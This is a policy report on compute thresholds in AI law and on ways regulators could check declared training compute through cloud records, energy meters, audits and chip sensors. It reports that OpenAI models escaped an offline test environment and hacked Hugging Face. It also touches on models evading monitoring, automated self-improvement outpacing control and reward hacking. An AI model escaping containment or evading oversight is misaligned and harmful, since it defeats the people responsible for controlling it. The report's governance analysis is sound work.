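GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Every earlier GPT model had used far more than its predecessor. Transformer attributes the reversal partly to a chip shortage and partly to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

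### Compute spent after training

Using more compute at inference, for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, improves a model's results without increasing its training compute. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, for example when it depends on whether a piece of software breaks.

Caputo (2025) warned early in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules in the United States, the EU, Britain and China largely assumed that more pre-training was the path to more advanced AI. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model after training it, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference, which needs no additional training.

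Adding a threshold for inference compute may not help much, because total inference compute mainly measures how popular a model is, and the amount behind a single dangerous result may be too small to notice. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If an attacker ran it 1,000 times on one problem, at a million tokens per attempt, that would take 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.002% of the model's training compute. A chatbot of the same size that wrote a trillion tokens a day would pass the training total in 47 days, mostly on harmless requests.

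### Equal compute, different data

A compute total also doesn't reflect the quality of the training text. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, a page of spam adds as much compute as an equally long page from a good textbook.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, measured how much the choice of training data matters. Participants select data from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, and the model design and training method are fixed. In one set of runs, each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, which takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team kept the tenth of the pages that a small classifier rated highest, and changed only the examples of good text that the classifier had learned from. The trained model averaged about 36 across 22 tasks when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41 when they were popular explanations from Reddit and helpful answers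 to instructions.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer on its best dataset. It scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and took 6.6 times less compute to train. Data doesn't explain the whole difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model for far longer than was efficient to improve it without raising the cost of running it. Still, at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a 6.6-fold reduction in compute would take almost two years.

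A better dataset than DataComp-LM's soon followed. In *Nemotron-CC*, Dan Su and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on their best data scored 59.0% on MMLU, and the one trained on DataComp-LM's data scored 53.4%.

Researchers can often use small models to predict which dataset will be better for a larger model. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 different datasets. When they compared two datasets using models with 150 million parameters, they picked the better one for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

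Training data can also change one dangerous ability without affecting others. The study *Deep Ignorance* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data either included texts relevant to biological weapons or had them filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach it to them. Compute totals would not have distinguished these models, even though they differed in an ability that matters to a security agency.

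A record of the training data would therefore help a regulator interpret a compute figure. The regulator still couldn't use it to adjust the figure precisely for data quality, because nobody has a general formula for how much extra compute a better dataset is equivalent to, and the amount differs between skills.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the fullest case against thresholds. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments have implemented them are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She points out that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B within about a year of that model's release. It used about a fifth of the training compute, by the 6ND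 formula. Hooker also stresses that post-training and inference add capability that the training total doesn't include, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict useful skills.

She doesn't want to abandon compute altogether. If governments keep thresholds, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk.

Defenders mostly accept her facts but dispute her conclusions. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, so they can tolerate a loose correlation between compute and capability. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues take a similar view and would add capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues limit their framework to training and treat inference as an open problem.

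Another reply to the Falcon example is that it compares models from different years, whereas a regulator looking for the most advanced models only has to rank those available at one time. Compute can rank this year's models correctly even if a given amount of it doesn't indicate the same level of capability a decade later.

That reply worked better when leading developers competed mainly on the size of their pre-training runs. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out within months of each other, and GPT-4.5 was less capable despite having more pre-training. Even so, Hooker's conclusion seems too strong for models trained with very little compute. Nobody has produced a leading general-purpose model with 10²² FLOP, so a very low total is still decent evidence that a general model is not at the frontier. Compute is much less useful for distinguishing models whose totals are within about a factor of ten of each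 other, which is where legislators have been setting thresholds.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish, who is now at Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. backslashN reports that he later clarified that the figure includes post-training. He gave no total for any individual model.

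McCandlish and Kaplan led the 2020 study that made compute look like such a good predictor. But McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect. He still considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

It also casts doubt on a common way of estimating the training compute of leading models, which is to extrapolate from growth up to 2024. That method gives around 10²⁷ FLOP, similar to the figure David Sacks had given four days earlier. For most of the Claude models released in 2026, this is at least ten times too high.

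A claim about most models allows for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. Nesov guesses that Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, but fewer to train Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If he is right, California's threshold still covers the company's best models but misses those just behind them.

McCandlish thinks the 10²⁶ threshold is too high. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models. He also thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

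### The Hugging Face attack

McCandlish also argues that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot".

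He reportedly bases this on a review by the state of California. The review is probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Pho (2026) had already reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. If the compute threshold was the reason, models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were able to escape a test and attack a company, which would be a serious failure for a threshold meant to find the most dangerous models.

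But the compute threshold can't be the only reason. Under SB 53, companies must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law defines catastrophic risk in terms such as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would not have had to report the attack unless it caused harm of that kind, even if its models had used 10²⁷ operations.

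The review's recommendations address this second gap. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, usually within two days instead of 15. The attack is therefore good evidence that SB 53 was too narrow, but weaker evidence about where the compute threshold should be.

### Lower or moving thresholds

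The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. At the historical rate, cutting it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress, after which the state would have to cut it again.

A threshold could fall automatically, on a published schedule, to keep pace with improvements in algorithms. If the EU had lowered its systemic-risk threshold this way since 2023, at the central rate, it would now be around 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than the roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, a small and long outdated model. Raising the threshold as frontier models use more compute has a different problem, because the Claude figures suggest that the most capable models are no longer the ones trained with the most compute.

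Pachocki proposes replacing compute with loss, which would account for better algorithms and data because both lower it. Developers could also measure loss before post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test text and training data, so their figures aren't comparable yet, and that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning. Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the measure once it mattered, and that a limit on pre-training might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using loss as the only trigger, but it could still be useful as a warning that a new base model may have abilities nobody has tested for.

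### Triggers based on the company

A law could instead cover every model from a company that spends enough on AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices and speeds used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $125 million, or just over 1% of that quarter's spending. Most of the company's compute therefore goes to uses that a per-model threshold doesn't count, such as serving customers and running experiments.

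Spending is hard to hide, and better algorithms don't push a large company below a spending threshold. A company trigger can also cover models that are still in testing, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face. California's recommendations go partway toward this approach by having companies report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share used by AI systems that do AI research, which the state could cap. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research carefully, or companies will relabel it.

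A company trigger doesn't identify which models need attention, and it misses capable models from small companies. For example, someone who fine-tunes a powerful open model for cyberattacks may spend very little. Adding a fairly low compute threshold could help identify unfamiliar developers who start large training runs.

### Triggers based on tested capability

Capability tests avoid most of the problems with compute because they detect improvements whatever the cause. Kaplan favours them over a single limit on loss. The measures he lists include benchmark indexes that measure models after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

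*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the state's advisers, proposed thresholds that combine several factors, including benchmark performance and the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. SB 53 nevertheless kept compute as its test for a frontier model.

Lawmakers would still have to decide which models to test. Testing only models above a compute threshold would miss capable models below it, while testing every model would be enormously expensive. The company trigger helps by identifying a short list of developers whose models should all be tested, whatever their training compute. For those developers, the compute figure matters mainly for deciding when to begin testing.

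### Rules for inference

A threshold on inference compute would mostly catch popular services, so the alternative is to regulate how companies run their models. Ansari examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a company is running, and enforcing limits. He judges that 15 already have a commercial basis, meaning that a major provider uses the underlying technology today. This doesn't prove that the technology works as regulation.

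Cloud companies are a natural target for such rules. Governments could require them to identify their customers, as banks must. This is easier for training, which involves a few large customers with long bookings, than for inference, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy.

Ansari's assessment holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A user who can fine-tune a model can also remove any safeguards built into it. Open models are the hardest case, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately and use as much inference compute as they can pay for.

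## Can a declared compute figure be checked?

The public has to take McCandlish's statement about the Claude models on trust, and regulators are in much the same position with the figures developers report to them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical way to confirm reported training compute. Published documents don't help much either. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% from the information released with them.

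A developer may understate the compute used in a declared training run, or it may not declare the run at all. In the first case, the regulator knows which model to ask about and can demand documents. In the second, it has to find the run, which takes quite different methods.

### Comparing one estimate with another

The easiest check is to calculate the same total in more than one way. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's hardware estimate, based on chips and hours, with its parameter estimate, based on model size and number of tokens. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. The European Commission can already request the inputs to both estimates, so it needs no new law to make this check.

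A small gap between compute estimates is little evidence of a false declaration, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Honest estimates can also differ by much more. If the Commission's 1-billion-parameter example is Llama 3.2 1B, its two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, and the model would fail the test even though nobody had lied.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how to count compute could create loopholes. Such ambiguities also make mistakes hard to tell from fraud. For example, a developer that generates synthetic text on its training cluster may include that work in one estimate and leave it out of the other. A more than tenfold gap between the estimates is therefore a good reason to ask for detailed records, but not enough to justify a fine.

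Energy records provide a third estimate. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A regulator can divide that energy by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then multiply by the chips' speed. An electricity company or data-centre operator may have read the meter, in which case the developer doesn't control the number. But the records must be detailed enough to separate the training run from everything else in the building, and the regulator still has to guess the chips' utilisation.

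Suppose the developers of two invented models, Plover and Kestrel, each declare 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The estimates below assume that the chips achieve 41% of their peak speed, as Meta's did, and that each H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling.

| Evidence | Plover | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data: 100 billion parameters, 13.3 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
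| Developer's chip records: 8,000 H100s for 35 days | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Metered electricity | 7.5 GWh, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 72 GWh, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Largest gap from the declared figure | 1.4 times | 13 times |

Plover passes the check, but Kestrel fails. Kestrel's first two estimates agree because its developer supplied both, while the estimate from the electricity meter is higher. The regulator would then have to ask what else the building was used for, since the extra electricity might have gone on serving customers.

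Even if Plover passes, its compute could be on either side of the threshold. Two of its estimates are below 10²⁵ and one is above. If the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed, the same 7.5 GWh would imply 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60% it would imply 1.6 × 10²⁵.

Suppose Plover's developer had really trained on 23 trillion tokens, using 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but declared less. An estimate from accurate chip records would be 1.7 times the declared total, which is still within the normal range. The comparison can expose a developer that hides nine-tenths of its compute, but not one that hides two-fifths. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect carefully falsified reports, because the regulator never sees the hardware.

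### What cloud providers can confirm

A cloud company that rents out chips can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. To bill customers and keep its machines running, it already records which chips each customer rented and for how long, how the chips were connected, how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, busy for weeks, strongly suggest a large training run.

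Software can sort the jobs further. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. But if one job in 100 is a training run, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, about five out of six jobs it flags will not be training runs. Ansari also notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on customers trying to disguise their work.

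The easiest figure for the provider to calculate is a compute budget, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the rental period and an assumed utilisation. For 10,000 H100s rented for 60 days, at the speed Meta achieved, the budget is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer can't have trained a model of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips in that time, but it may have trained one model above the EU's threshold, or several below it, or spent half the time on failed experiments. The records therefore mainly give an upper bound. Erben and colleagues say that traffic data can make this bound more precise, but that it still wouldn't be a measurement of a single run.

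The bound also covers only one provider. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth $895 billion, nearly all for data centres and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Its suppliers include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. To get an upper bound for Anthropic, a regulator would have to collect records from all of them and convert the figures for several types of chip into a common unit.

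Cloud records are much weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google rents out chips and also trains Gemini, so its cloud records about Gemini are effectively another statement from the developer. Separate companies can have close ties too. Infobae quotes an analyst who describes Anthropic as a customer, competitor, sales channel and investment of the large cloud companies. A provider in that position has reasons not to volunteer awkward information.

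European regulators have a further problem, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to research that Erben and colleagues cite. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or arrange cooperation with other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary system, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records and submit them as proof of compliance. An honest developer close to the threshold might welcome this, but a dishonest one would not request the records.

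### Finding a run that nobody declared

Undeclared runs are easier for the EU to find because its duties apply to models on the European market, and a company can't sell a model in secret. The Commission can compare the capable models on sale with the notifications it has received and ask about any that don't appear there. It is much harder to find a model that a company uses only internally, or one that a government trains in breach of an international agreement.

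One way to check is to identify everyone who rents enough chips for a large training run. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 would have required American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. Customers who spread their work across providers would stay below the warning levels unless the providers shared their totals.

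A recent American rule sets such a limit very low. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The department treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. At Meta's speed, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so very few serious training runs could fit under a limit of that size. However, the rule is meant to restrict China's access to chips, and it doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States.

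Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters. Some of the information is public (Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), and governments could require chip makers to report large sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI to show how much public information reveals. Of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but only 15% to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

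Satellites can help with checking, mainly because data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At Meta's speed per chip, a site of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁶ in just over nine months. So a site slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about a month.

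Electricity use can also reveal a large site, but a regulator can't tell from a meter reading alone whether the site is training AI or doing other computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models need less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Developers can also train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to follow, but tracking them does not help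 with chips that have already disappeared.

A regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, without access to hardware. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, so the regulator can estimate the model's loss from its scores and then its compute from that loss. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that are supposedly far below the threshold.

Estimating compute from a model's loss magnifies errors. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so compute is roughly proportional to loss to the power of −20. If the regulator's estimate of the loss is off by 5%, its compute estimate will be off by a factor of about 2.7. Better algorithms, better data and post-training add further uncertainty. A surprisingly high score may therefore mean that the developer hid some compute or that it trained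 its model unusually well, and the second explanation has become much more common.

Employees may be the best source for both problems, because they know about training runs that their company hasn't declared and about figures it has falsified. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's expert panel wants to extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

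### Making the chip-hours add up

Compute accounting is meant to solve both problems together. A company or country declares all its AI chips and everything it uses them for. Auditors check those uses and add up the chip-hours. If the verified uses account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run, and nobody has to search the declared data centres for one.

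The share of a company's compute that auditors must account for depends on the size of the company and the threshold. At Meta's speed, 100,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, auditors would have to account for at least 68% of the compute. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP they would need 97%, or 99.7% if the company had a million such chips. A low threshold is hardest to enforce against the largest companies, because a run that exceeds it may use only a tiny fraction of their compute.

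Baker and colleagues divide the work into four parts. Auditors must check that the company produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the properties the rules require. They must also account for the use of every known data centre, and make sure nobody has hidden others. The accounts only cover chips the auditors know about, so finding hidden data centres still depends on registers, satellites and informants.

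Auditors can test the declarations by rerunning a random sample of the jobs and checking whether they get the same results. They would have to do this on a cluster that both they and the company trust not to leak code or data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes keeping a record, which the operator can't alter, of the data going in and out of a cluster. An auditor could then compare this record with the declared jobs. With either method, lawmakers would still have to decide which jobs to allow.

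*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses a possible agreement between countries such as the United States and China. Its author expects that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. This objection is weaker for a law like the EU's, which uses a compute total only to decide which models get more attention.

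### Audited disclosures of what compute is for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains in detail how a company could account for its compute. Dean and Larsen want governments to be able to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable, which requires someone to be able to check that share. Their proposal, published on 17 November, has four steps.

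1. **Logging.** The company records every job it runs, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Research jobs also need the owner, the code and the datasets, along with links to any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that it started in turn. For customer requests, the log includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also keeps the text itself, unless the company has agreed not to retain it.
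2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
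4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In one illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, research that improves capabilities takes 64% and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% goes to customer requests whose results the company later uses for training. Safeguards that check for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

The random sample of projects is clever because it lets outsiders check the classification with little effort. Dean and Larsen propose making each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were used to improve capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the project from the company's description.

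Dean and Larsen want companies to put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in documents with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. They expect that executives facing those penalties would have their own staff check the figures carefully.

Anthropic's IPO filing is already a partial precedent. It breaks down the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most went on research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The split is in dollars rather than chip-hours, and it doesn't separate research that improves capabilities from research that doesn't.

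Auditors would have to check that the compute they can see was used as the company says, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI development needs both checks. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, fails if the company can run the model on unmonitored chips.

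Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have much more to gain from getting around it. They worry most about compute that belongs to someone else and capabilities research labelled as something else, both of which they say can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure.

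That figure is the proposers' estimate of what a future system could achieve. If it means six percentage points of a company's compute, the system would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that uses 64% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 20%. It would be less suitable for enforcing a cap, because a company limited to 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than the law allowed.

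A 6% error would not rule out a hidden training run at a large company either. Over 90 days, 6% of the compute from a million H100s running at Meta's speed is 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times the EU's threshold. An allocation audit shows roughly how a company divides its resources, but the AI Act requires a total for each model. An auditor could still use the log from the first step to help work out that total, by adding up the chip-hours of the jobs that contributed to the model.

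The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that a simpler system of staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to verify how a company allocates its compute, if penalties were harsh enough. The Project would still prefer auditors with as much internal access as a privileged employee.

### California's recommendation

The day after Dean and Larsen published their proposal, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented the expert panel's 85-page report in Washington. Part of it covers the danger that AI systems will develop successive versions of themselves faster than people can control them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The panel recommends compute reports that include how much compute developers use to automate AI development.

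The figure California wants is narrower than the "capabilities" share in Dean and Larsen's proposal. An experiment that a human researcher designs and starts would count as capabilities work, but it might not count as automated development. To measure California's figure, a company has to know whether a person or an AI agent was responsible for each job. Dean and Larsen's log would record this because it links each research job to the agent that started it, but ordinary billing records would not.

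Researchers' work will be hard to separate from agents' work when the two collaborate, as they now do at most leading companies. An agent may write the code for an experiment that a person chose, or choose an experiment that a person then approves. Unless the state defines which of these cases count, two companies with the same practices could report very different figures, and an auditor could confirm both.

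The panel's proposal has no legal force yet. State legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### Which hardware methods are ready

The ideal check would be a counter inside each chip that recorded every operation and that the owner couldn't alter. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how ready they are for use. The table combines some of these ratings with Baker and colleagues' assessments of methods that rely on staff or external devices.

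| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Ready | Each provider sees only its own chips |
| Power monitoring to find large sites | Ready | Can't identify AI training without other evidence |
| Physical inspection | Ready | Takes a lot of staff and isn't continuous |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Depend on someone coming forward |
| Customer identification and chip registers | Near-term | Need cooperation between companies and countries |
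| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |
| Network taps and power sensors on clusters | Needs research | Operators could probably get around current versions |
| Secure chip areas that certify a job | Needs research | Existing versions don't cover large training runs |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Methods are still at an early stage |

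One counter design that Ansari describes would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip and use less than 1% of its area. But Ansari also cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a regulator ordered counters today, enough chips might not be in use until 2034.

Sensors outside the chip could be deployed sooner because they work with existing hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to measure the electric current flowing into an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and trained a detector only on the permitted kinds of work, idling and inference. The detector flagged anything that didn't resemble them, so it didn't need examples of cheating.

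The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In another test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results for a small experiment, but a data centre is a much harder setting. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also needs a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson let training contaminate that recording, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Somebody would therefore have to supervise the first recording in person.

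In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify already or soon. Baker and colleagues were more cautious the same year, and expected operators to be able to get around both on-chip and external verification devices until research had made substantial progress. The two assessments differ largely because Baker and colleagues had in mind a government determined to hide a violation. A company that sells to the public has less freedom to cheat, because its staff can report it, its suppliers keep records and a regulator can fine it.

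Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that registering and inspecting chip factories and data centres would resemble US regulation of addictive medicines, whose makers and pharmacies must register, keep records and accept inspections. The comparison works well for a register of chips, but less well for a full log of a company's research jobs, which would be far more valuable to a competitor than a pharmacy's stock list.

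For the next few years, people will have to do much of the checking that hardware can't yet do. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, install cameras to check that none are removed, and compare the total with the company's declarations. That would give a regulator a sound upper bound on the compute available at the site, but the inspectors would still need the company's logs to find out how much of it went into one model.

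## What do rules and standards for training-data quality measure?

A compute threshold applies one number to every developer, but rules on training data rarely do. International standards provide formulas for data quality and let each organisation choose its own pass mark. EU law states its requirements in words rather than numbers. China has a numerical test, though it mostly measures how much prohibited content a dataset contains. Other laws only require developers to describe their data.

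### How a data-quality standard works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main standards for data quality. ISO/IEC 25012 (2008) defines 15 characteristics of good data, such as accuracy and completeness. ISO/IEC 25024, *Measurement of data quality* (2015), sets out how to measure them. Both apply to any kind of data, including a shop's customer records.

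The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series adapts this work to machine learning. Its part on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), keeps 14 of the older characteristics and adds nine, including balance, relevance and representativeness. An organisation applies it in three steps:

1. It picks the characteristics that matter for its purpose, such as completeness.
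2. It picks a measure for each one, which is a formula that produces a number.
3. It sets a target that the data must meet for a stated use.

The target can be a number or a judgement in words. The standard doesn't prescribe one, so a company can follow it fully and still set a very low target.

Most of the measures have the same simple form, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

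X = A / B

B is the number of elements that a requirement applies to, and A is the number that meet it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 wrist X-rays and wants to train a tool that spots fractures. Each X-ray comes with the patient's age and sex, the hospital, the type of machine, and a doctor's label that says whether the wrist is broken.

- Completeness of values: 100 of the 5,000 values are blank, so the score is 4,900 / 5,000, or 98%.
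- Completeness of records: the blanks affect 80 X-rays, so the score is 920 / 1,000, or 92%.
- Label accuracy: specialists recheck 200 labels and agree with 190, so the score is 95%.
- Balance: 400 wrists are broken and 600 are not, so the smaller group is 0.67 times the size of the larger one.

The label check compares labels with expert answers, following a formula in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report by the European standards body ETSI. The balance formula is a simple substitute for the ISO measures, which mostly concern images and the boxes people draw around objects in them.

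Unlike these four numbers, representativeness depends on the people the tool will serve, because it compares the dataset with them. One way to measure it is to take each age group's share of the dataset and its share of the patients, keep the smaller of the two, and add up the results. A dataset with the same age distribution as the patients would score 100%.

| Age group | Dataset | Patients at an adult hospital | Patients at a family clinic |
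|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| 16 to 64 | 68% | 65% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Overlap with the dataset | | 95% | 62% |

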